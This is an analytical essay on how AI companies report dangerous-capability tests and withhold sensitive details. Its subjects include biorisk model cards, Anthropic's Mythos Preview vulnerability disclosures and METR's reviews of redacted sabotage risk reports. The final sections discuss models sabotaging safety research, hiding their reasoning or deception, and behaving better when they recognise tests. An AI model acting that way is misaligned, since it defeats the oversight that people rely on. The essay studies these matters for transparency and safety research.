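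A company can assign a model to the lower level on weak evidence. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* rated that product High as a precaution, though the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Readers lose fairly little by not seeing the tests behind such a decision, because the company has already assumed the worse case. They lose more when a company decides that a model has not reached a level, since a mistake would leave a dangerous model with too little protection.

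### What the cards leave out

The STREAM checklist by McCaslin and colleagues has 28 criteria. A card earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. It loses no points for leaving out a sensitive detail that an independent body has checked and vouched for. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a card can score well by fully describing a bad test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to three cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly for their unusual detail. On its best-reported test, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of the 23 criteria that applied, and Google met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Seven of the criteria were not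 met by any company on any test. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. They admit that reasonable people could score the cards differently, and they invited the companies to dispute the scores.

None of the companies printed a sample question from these tests. Safety is part of the reason, but a question with the pathogen's name and other dangerous details blacked out would satisfy STREAM, and OpenAI had published one like that in 2024. A sample matters most when the test is private. Anthropic, for example, used 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

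Google also left out human experts' scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published papers, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test. The experts' scores were already public, so Google had no safety reason to omit them. Without them, readers could see that the model had improved but not that it had caught up with experts.

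The version of a test can matter as much as the comparison. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version that asked the models to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, later asked them to choose every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But a reader of the card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

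Companies differ in how much they disclose about the experts who test their models. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic named the firms involved, including SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte, but its expert questioning at the higher danger level came from one unnamed specialist over two days. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that OpenAI did not say whether the people who probed o3 for biological risks were experts. Google did not name the outside testers it used for Gemini 3 Pro. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that named testers could at least have confirmed Google's basic facts.

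Outside testers can also publish their own results, even unflattering ones. OpenAI gave the nonprofit SecureBio access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. SecureBio reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refused more than 90%. This refusal rate measures the model's safeguards, not what the model could do without them.

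Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own on Claude Opus 4 and relied on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. A US nuclear agency tests Claude for nuclear and radiological risks but gives Anthropic only high-level figures and guidance. Anthropic does not publish those results.

To judge a low score, readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to raise it. Testers can rewrite their prompts, give the model tools, let it think for longer or allow it several attempts. None of the three companies described this work fully. Anthropic said it gave Claude search and research tools for tests of knowledge, and used versions without safeguards when it had them. But it ran one set of laboratory questions without search or biology software. On one virology task, the finished model outperformed the versions without safeguards, so removing a model's refusals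 does not guarantee that testers see its full ability.

Anthropic releases some of its most capable models in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers both forms of a single model. The Fable form has extra safeguards that block some biology tasks, so readers need to know which form produced a biology score.

For most of its tests on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published the score at which it would start to worry. Ho and Berg found no clear equivalents from OpenAI, Google or Meta. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its definition of the higher danger level, so that it depended on whether a model could replace the rare top specialists that a new weapon would require. Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this made the level harder to reach, and that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. "Below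 the threshold" may therefore mean different things in cards published before and after the change.

### Planning a weapon with and without Claude Opus 4

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a task to two groups of people, only one of which can use the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading companies to report such a trial for its main model in mid-2025.

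Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, so Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53 times. It had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

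The result was within the acceptable limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the lower danger level. Its other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable, 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% reassuring, above 80% a sign of danger | 83% and 72%, with up to five attempts |
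| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the mark |
| Weapons knowledge questions | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3. It published all these figures but gave no rule for combining them, so readers could not have predicted whether the virology results alone would have led Anthropic to the same decision if the planning trial had produced an uplift of 1.5. Reed and colleagues found that no company had said what results would have changed its conclusion.

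A reader who wanted to check the planning trial would also need to know:

- how Anthropic assigned people to the groups, and whether the graders knew who had used Claude
- what scientific training the participants had, since the lower danger level concerns people with basic technical backgrounds
- where the marks of 2.8 and 5 came from
- the highest possible score
- what the margin of 13 percentage points that Anthropic gave for both averages means
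- how much the score reflected the "critical failures" that every participant's plan contained
- how Deloitte had changed its grading since the previous round of tests.

Ho and Berg noticed that the danger mark, five times the control group's 25%, is 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, no model could have reached that mark in this trial, however capable.

The margin matters because the groups were so small. If it describes how widely individual scores varied, a rough calculation for groups of nine puts the true uplift between 1.8 and 3.6. If it is a 95% margin of error on each average, the range widens to about 1.4 to 4.4. Both ranges include 2.8, so the trial could not show whether the uplift was acceptable by Anthropic's own standard. That uncertainty supports the decision to add safeguards, but it would have been a serious weakness if Anthropic had used the trial to declare the model safe.

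Everything on this list could be published safely except the grading list, which presumably sets out the steps to a weapon. STREAM's compromise, in which an independent reviewer reads the material and states in the card whether the scores were sensible, would work well there. Anthropic said that some of its thresholds and results were too sensitive to publish, and that it gave the complete assessment to its outside testing partners. This notice is vaguer than a marked redaction, because readers know that something is missing but not from which test.

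### Whether the tests measure real risk

Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies' biological tests for Epoch AI and asked whether readers could learn much about the danger even from a fully reported test. Automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. These tests are easy to repeat and allow comparisons between companies, but models had scored almost perfectly on most of the public ones and outscored human experts on many.

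A poor score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is much harder to interpret because making a weapon involves difficulties that no set of questions covers. Ho and Berg found the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common tests because its questions draw on practical experience that is hard to find online. They disputed Anthropic's description of it as saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between strong models. The best score at the time was about 44%, so models had beaten the experts but could still improve a lot.

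Sceptics argue that the main obstacles are physical. A would-be attacker needs manual skill, which takes practice, and a laboratory, which is expensive to equip and hard to assemble unnoticed. Written tests measure neither. Ho and Berg thought these objections were valid but possibly overstated, because virologists do not consider manual skill clearly more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

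Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, because the tests could not rule out this possibility either. Some of this uncertainty came from secrecy. Ho and Berg accepted that companies had to withhold some details, but did not believe that safety explained omissions such as the range of possible scores. They also noted that a company has a reason to test or report too little, since finding a danger brings extra restrictions on its product.

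SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* agrees that trials with people in real laboratories would be the strongest evidence, but argues that cheaper tests are still useful as weaker evidence. By the time it was published, researchers had run a large laboratory trial and published it in detail.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and received no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. Half, chosen at random, could search the internet but not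 use AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and the Gemini 2.5 series. These were the models whose cards Reed and colleagues had scored.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

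The trial therefore cannot rule out that AI helped. The team chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The results still make a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least for these models and tasks.

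It also gives outsiders some evidence about the companies' question-and-answer tests. Models that outscored specialists on virology questions did not make beginners competent in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that an expert would catch but a novice may not. This fits Ho and Berg's warning about high scores, and suggests that a company should not treat "better than experts" in a card as a measure of what a beginner can do with the model.

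Hong and colleagues' trial is much less informative about Anthropic's planning trial, even though both included Claude Opus 4. Anthropic graded written plans for acquiring a weapon, while Hong and colleagues measured success at the laboratory bench and supplied the equipment and materials. The top of their range, 2.62, is therefore not comparable to Anthropic's mark of 2.8. Their participants were also paid volunteers with four hours of training in how to use AI. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models, and newer models may help more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

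The comparison is fairer when limited to reporting. Hong and colleagues published how they recruited and assigned people, what counted as success, how they kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI, and which rules they changed along the way. They admitted that the trial was too small. In doing so, they answered most of the questions that Anthropic left open. An advisory board that included biosecurity experts considered the risks of publishing and approved it. Publication was easier for Hong and colleagues because their tasks involved no weapon, but a company could describe its participants and statistics in the same way without releasing its grading list. The trial was not wholly independent of the companies, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it and had a seat on the advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design.

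### Late, short and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. Fortune (2025) reported that this broke promises the company had made at a White House meeting in 2023 and an international summit in 2024. A few weeks later, Google published a card that an AI governance expert called meager, according to Fortune. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a detailed report would follow once the models were generally available. The version that Reed and colleagues scored is dated 27 June, three months after the launch.

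Google reasoned that the model was still a preview. The label makes little difference to an outsider, because people were already using the model and its dangerous abilities did not depend on what Google called the release. OpenAI gave a similar reason that April for publishing no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model".

xAI, Elon Musk's company, was slower still. The Future of Life Institute found no card at all for Grok 3. xAI had written in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four biological tests, but Ho and Berg could not find out whether it ever ran them. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But according to Campsie and colleagues, the first Grok model with extensive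 documentation was Grok 4.6, in August 2026.

Other companies published on time but said little about weapons. Meta reported that experts had tested Llama 4 for weapons risks but gave no results. DeepSeek's 22-page report on R1 contained no safety tests, although the company had released the weights.

The Future of Life Institute counted 122 pages in the Claude 4 card, about 32 in the card for o3 and o4-mini, and 17 in Google's preview card. OpenAI met about as many of STREAM's criteria on a single test as Anthropic did, in about a quarter of the pages. Anthropic used much of the extra space to report more tests, including ten on biology, and to describe the model's general behaviour.

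The gap in length persisted in 2026. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 cards containing about 476,000 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's April card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI's longest card in the collection was for GPT-6 Astra, at about 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*. Google DeepMind summarises its safety tests in its model cards and puts the full results in separate reports, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A reader who opens only the card will miss much of the evidence, which is why STREAM gives no credit for information published elsewhere.

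## Claude Mythos Preview and other cyber findings published without their details

### The November 2025 espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and reported that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign.

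The report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces that help defenders recognise an intruder, such as the internet addresses used in an attack and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Other companies could have used them to search their own records for the same hackers. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a cybersecurity researcher in Britain, criticised the omission. Beaumont added that hackers could already do what Anthropic described with existing tools, and that outsiders had little to check. A security consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted logs that would verify the campaign, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

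Indicators would mainly have helped other possible victims. Investigators often withhold them to avoid telling attackers what they know, but that reason was weaker once Anthropic announced that it had caught the group. Anthropic may also have had few to offer, since hackers who use common tools leave few distinctive traces.

The logs would have helped outsiders check the figure of 80 to 90%, which depends on Anthropic's own records of how the hackers used Claude. Publishing the logs in full might have taught other hackers to get around Claude's safeguards. An independent investigator could still read them in private and publish a conclusion, as McCaslin and colleagues propose for weapons tests.

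### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Five months later, Anthropic withheld much more, but it gave a reason and promised to publish some of the material. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before other people had similar models. The same day, it published the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a redacted assessment of the risks from the model's own behaviour.

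In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's tests of the model. In one test, which left out some of the Firefox browser's defences, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times using flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed. The company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. The team also report finding thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

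The team withheld the details of more than 99% of the new flaws because they had no patch yet, and admitted that this made some of its claims "difficult to verify". It also said that the exploits it could discuss were the simplest ones, which would mean that the public examples understated the model's ability. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) took the opposite view and called the examples "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Readers could not tell which view was right because they could see less than 1% of the flaws.

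They particularly lacked the rate of false alarms. A model that finds a hundred real flaws is much less useful if it also reports thousands of false ones, because skilled people have to sort through them all. Anthropic reported that its outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but this doesn't show how many of the model's unfiltered reports were wrong. The team found almost no false alarms for one common class of flaw, where software can automatically confirm whether a report is real. It conceded that it had no such check for flaws in a program's logic.

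Anthropic's partners (about 50 companies and the Pentagon) were also under secrecy rules at first. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained to Anthropic, saying that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks, Gizmodo reported. In May 2026, Anthropic began letting partners share their findings with other security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*.

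### What a hash can prove

Anthropic offered hashes as a partial substitute for the missing details. A hash is a short string of characters that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or find another file with the same hash. Publishing a hash today and the file next year therefore proves that the file existed today.

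In the April post, Anthropic published the hashes of 15 documents, each containing an exploit or a report of a flaw. It promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's makers.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the file "could be empty". Even after publication, a matching hash would show only that Anthropic had the document in April, not that Mythos Preview had found the flaw without human help or that the 15 documents were typical of the thousands of others. Until publication, the hashes mostly gave Anthropic a reason to be honest, since a trivial or missing document would embarrass it later.

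On 17 July, 101 days after the post, Anthropic still listed all 15 documents only as hashes. This did not necessarily break its promise, because the 135 days started when each flaw was reported to the software maker, and outsiders did not know those dates. But one document concerned a flaw that had become public on the morning of the post. Anthropic's general policy at the time was to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, so if the patch came out that morning, the wait ended on 22 May.

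### Whether the details followed

On 22 May Anthropic opened a public dashboard for the flaws its models had found in open-source software. It had by then reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers of 281 projects, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. (Maintainers are the people who look after a piece of software, often as volunteers.)

The dashboard includes a ledger in which each entry begins as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings after it has told the maintainers, and names the project once the time allowed for a fix has passed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a reader can check a published finding by downloading the underlying file, computing its hash and comparing the result with the ledger. The ledger uses longer hashes than the April post, so readers cannot look up the original 15 in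 it directly.

The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the hashes. Each entry has a "date committed" from Anthropic's own records, which can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or published the hash. An outsider can prove only that a document existed by the time its hash first appeared in public, and someone has to keep old copies of the page to establish when that was.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, checked the ledger twice. In a June post, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), he reported that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being revealed and that another 168 would reach it within a month. Anthropic did not update the ledger until late August, so any of the 168 without an extension appeared there late, if at all.

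The second check, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the ledger showed 202. The ledger also contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the reviewed findings were real. But Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new hash, so that comparison is less damaging than it looks. Anthropic did have to correct its records in November, when it lowered three of its totals, mainly after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

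Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply rules specific to their projects, which Claude cannot see. The security firms Anthropic hired agreed with Claude much more often than the maintainers did, but maintainers probably know best how people use their software.

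By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. The ledger held 7,349 hashes. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of nearly 38,000 candidate flaws and confirmed 94% of those reviewed, which partly answers the question about false alarms. But the reviewed flaws were not a random sample, because Anthropic gave priority to the most serious findings. The 94% also includes flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers were unlikely to fix.

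Anthropic therefore published many details, although some came late and most of the flaws were still secret in November. Most of those still secret had no known patch, so withholding their details still had a purpose. But the protection was limited, because attackers could find the flaws themselves and would have no reason to tell anyone. In September, Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people had found the same flaws.

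Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a shorter target for publishing flaws reported on or after 1 January 2027: 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90. Anthropic will publish sooner if a patch comes out, though it will usually hold back the full technical details for another 30 days. Unless maintainers work faster, more flaws will become public before anyone has fixed them.

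### Early news and unauthorised access

News of Claude Mythos leaked before Anthropic announced the model, and Anthropic later lost control of access to it. On 30 March 2026, the trade publication PureAI reported that a misconfigured website system had exposed thousands of internal documents that month, revealing the model's existence. Anthropic confirmed the exposure but said it had no evidence of a wider breach or a loss of customer data. By then an outsider had saved a copy of a post about the model, according to iter.ca. The leak revealed the model at least a week early but did not let anyone use it.

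On 7 April, the day of the launch, members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview itself. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to Fortune (2026), they also guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices exposed in an earlier breach at another company. Bloomberg revealed the access on 21 April, after the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration. By then the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks, and it reportedly still had access.

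Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that the breach might also have exposed other Anthropic models. Bloomberg's source, who was familiar with the group, said it had not used Mythos Preview for hacking, but outsiders could not check this.

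The breach was less serious than the LLaMA leak, because the forum members used Mythos Preview through a contractor's system and Anthropic could still shut them out. But the public learned about them because they showed a journalist what they had done, and a foreign intelligence service that got in the same way would have kept quiet.

### Attempts to find the same flaws

Within weeks, security companies were testing whether less powerful models could find the same flaws as Mythos Preview. They could use only the few flaws that Anthropic had described publicly, so Anthropic's more impressive claims went untested.

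Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the start-up AISLE tested small, cheap models with public weights on several of these flaws. The models "recovered much of the same analysis", but AISLE had shown them the relevant code and supplied context, while Mythos Preview had searched for the flaws itself.

*Needles and haystacks*, from Semgrep, another security company, tested how much this help mattered. When Semgrep gave several models a whole file, as Anthropic had done, none correctly identified the flaw. They came closer when given only the part of the file that contained it. They identified it reliably only when given a precise description of how it worked, and Mythos Preview had already done the difficult part by working that out.

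AISLE replied with a second experiment, reported in *System Over Model*. It built a simple tool that scanned an entire codebase without being told where to look. The tool repeatedly detected one of Anthropic's main examples, even with a very small model, and found new flaws that maintainers confirmed. This is better evidence that cheap models can find flaws without being directed to them. But it is not a blind test of the original discovery, because AISLE designed the tool after Anthropic had shown what kind of flaw was there.

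Even a cheap model that often misses flaws can be useful if someone runs it on everything. In a passage that The Decoder quoted from AISLE's report, Fort compared many adequate detectives with one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. Whether this approach works depends on how many false alarms the model raises, because somebody has to check each report. AISLE's argument also covers only finding flaws, and The Decoder noted that Mythos Preview might still be better at turning them into exploits.

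Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of writing exploits, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Companies in Project Glasswing reported far more serious flaws after April, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

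Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and curl's maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. They had already searched the program with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding problems than those tools. The earlier tools may have left little to find, since curl is among the most carefully checked programs in the world.

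### When rivals caught up

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to succeed, in three of ten attempts. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two of ten. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. On the institute's hardest individual tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was available to the general public.

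But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had a stronger version, and the gap widened when AISI tested it.

| Simulated network | Mythos Preview, early version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, partners' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network, 32 steps | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in later testing | 6 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | None | None | 3 of 10 |

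For a while, people who thought OpenAI had caught up were comparing its public model with a different version of Mythos Preview from the one the partners used. This is why the STREAM checklist includes naming the exact version a company tested. A sceptic without access to the partners' version could not have discovered the difference alone.

OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview within five months. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, reported that between 1 and 3 September three leading AI companies either announced models with dangerous hacking abilities or restricted access to them. One of these models was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety policy. It earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the tests on which Mythos Preview had stood out.

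In August 2026, as it widened access to Mythos Preview's successor, Anthropic described the purpose of Project Glasswing as giving defenders time before similar models became generally available (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). There is some evidence that defenders used this time. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious flaws that major organisations published in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. OpenAI was running a similar effort by then, so Anthropic's limited release was not the only cause. The count also measures only how many flaws defenders found and published, and users remain exposed until they install the patches.

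### Google's quantum circuits

In March 2026, Google gave stronger evidence than a hash that its researchers had designed a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much other digital traffic. They estimated that such a machine could break a key in as little as nine minutes, though no existing quantum computer is large enough to do so.

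The team published its estimates but withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer would perform. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* argued that unsupported claims about quantum attacks could themselves damage public confidence in cryptocurrency. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it.

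Google wrote a program to check its secret circuit, ran it, and published a proof that the circuit had passed. According to Symbolic Software (2026), the proof covers two claims: that Google has a circuit of the stated size, and that on 9,024 test inputs the circuit gives correct answers for a central step of the attack. The inputs came from a mathematical procedure, so Google could not simply pick ones that its circuit handled well. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have about one chance in 8,000 of passing all the tests.

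Google's proof showed that the hidden circuit worked, whereas Anthropic's hashes could show only that the company had certain files, which might have been worthless. A similar proof might be possible for a software flaw, but to be useful it would normally have to name the program, which would tell attackers where to look.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks it. On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" that it had a much better circuit than Google's, although it had found no such circuit. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company exploited mistakes in Google's code. Google fixed the mistakes, which did not affect its scientific claims. Outsiders could find them because Google had published the checking program, even though it kept the circuit secret.

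By 2 June other researchers had reproduced and improved on Google's circuit, according to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Gidney, one of the Google paper's authors, had not expected the secret to last the year. Quantum circuits for different purposes share basic parts, such as those that add and multiply, so a better design for one part improves every circuit that uses it. To keep its circuit secret for longer, Google would also have had to stop publishing improvements to ordinary quantum arithmetic.

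## Anthropic's risk reports with marked redactions and outside reviewers

Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR read unpublished text and evidence behind its risk reports and publish a review. Anthropic has relied on human reviewers because no computer can test whether a safety argument still holds with paragraphs missing, whereas Google could use a computer test to prove that its hidden circuit worked. In its first three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the risk but found significant weaknesses in the arguments, few of them related to the redactions.

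### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first risk report for practice, since its policy would require such an argument only for models more capable than Claude Opus 4. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own initiative, such as corrupting safety research or hiding flaws in the company's code. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no lasting dangerous goals. It concluded that the risk of sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

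Anthropic (2025) cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse as grounds for its redactions, and later did the same for Claude Opus 4.6. It removed details of data filtering, training, the differences between models, and the state of its internal research. METR and Anthropic's technical staff could read the full text. Those staff included the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments and wrote its own review.

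Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions by four tests:

- Scope: what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- Balance: whether the cuts were a reasonable compromise between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any of the hidden text bore on METR's disagreements with the report.

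The materiality test is too narrow if read literally. A hidden passage can also matter because it persuades the reviewer to agree with a claim, which readers then have to accept without seeing the support for it. METR applied the test more broadly than its wording, and the only redactions it found material were of this kind.

Those redactions concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. Anthropic needed this evidence because its argument drew on experience with earlier models and it wanted the conclusion to cover Opus 4.1 as well. METR recommended adding a summary, and Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power and some details of how the two Opus models differed.

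With that addition, readers knew what kind of evidence existed but not what it showed. METR thought the remaining secrecy was appropriate. It found the cuts relatively small and said that publishing the missing text would have brought little benefit or even done harm. But METR could not directly verify the estimates of computing power, so on the point that depended most on hidden evidence, readers had to trust a reviewer that was itself relying on Anthropic.

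METR's questions were at least as useful as its access to the redacted passages. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, similar to one it had used with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. Several concerned whether training had discouraged Opus 4 from revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The correction mattered because Anthropic was relying on the model's reasoning to reveal deception.

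METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's answers. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers, to check whether they would give the same ones. It had completed only one interview by the time it finished, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

### Five redactions for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the assessment for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and reached the same conclusion about the risk. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for that model has five redacted passages, each with a footnote that gives a reason. Four footnotes cite "intellectual property protection" and one cites "public safety reasons".

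METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* applied the same four tests and qualified two of the five labels, which readers of the redacted report could not have done. One passage was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. For the public safety passage, METR would have added "operational security", a term that usually refers to details an intruder could use against an organisation.

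METR thought that disclosing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would do little to improve the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have disclosed part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

Its main objections were to arguments that every reader could see. Opus 4.6 might recognise tests and behave better during them, which would make the results less reassuring. Anthropic had also relied mainly on a small staff survey to show what the model could not do unsupervised.

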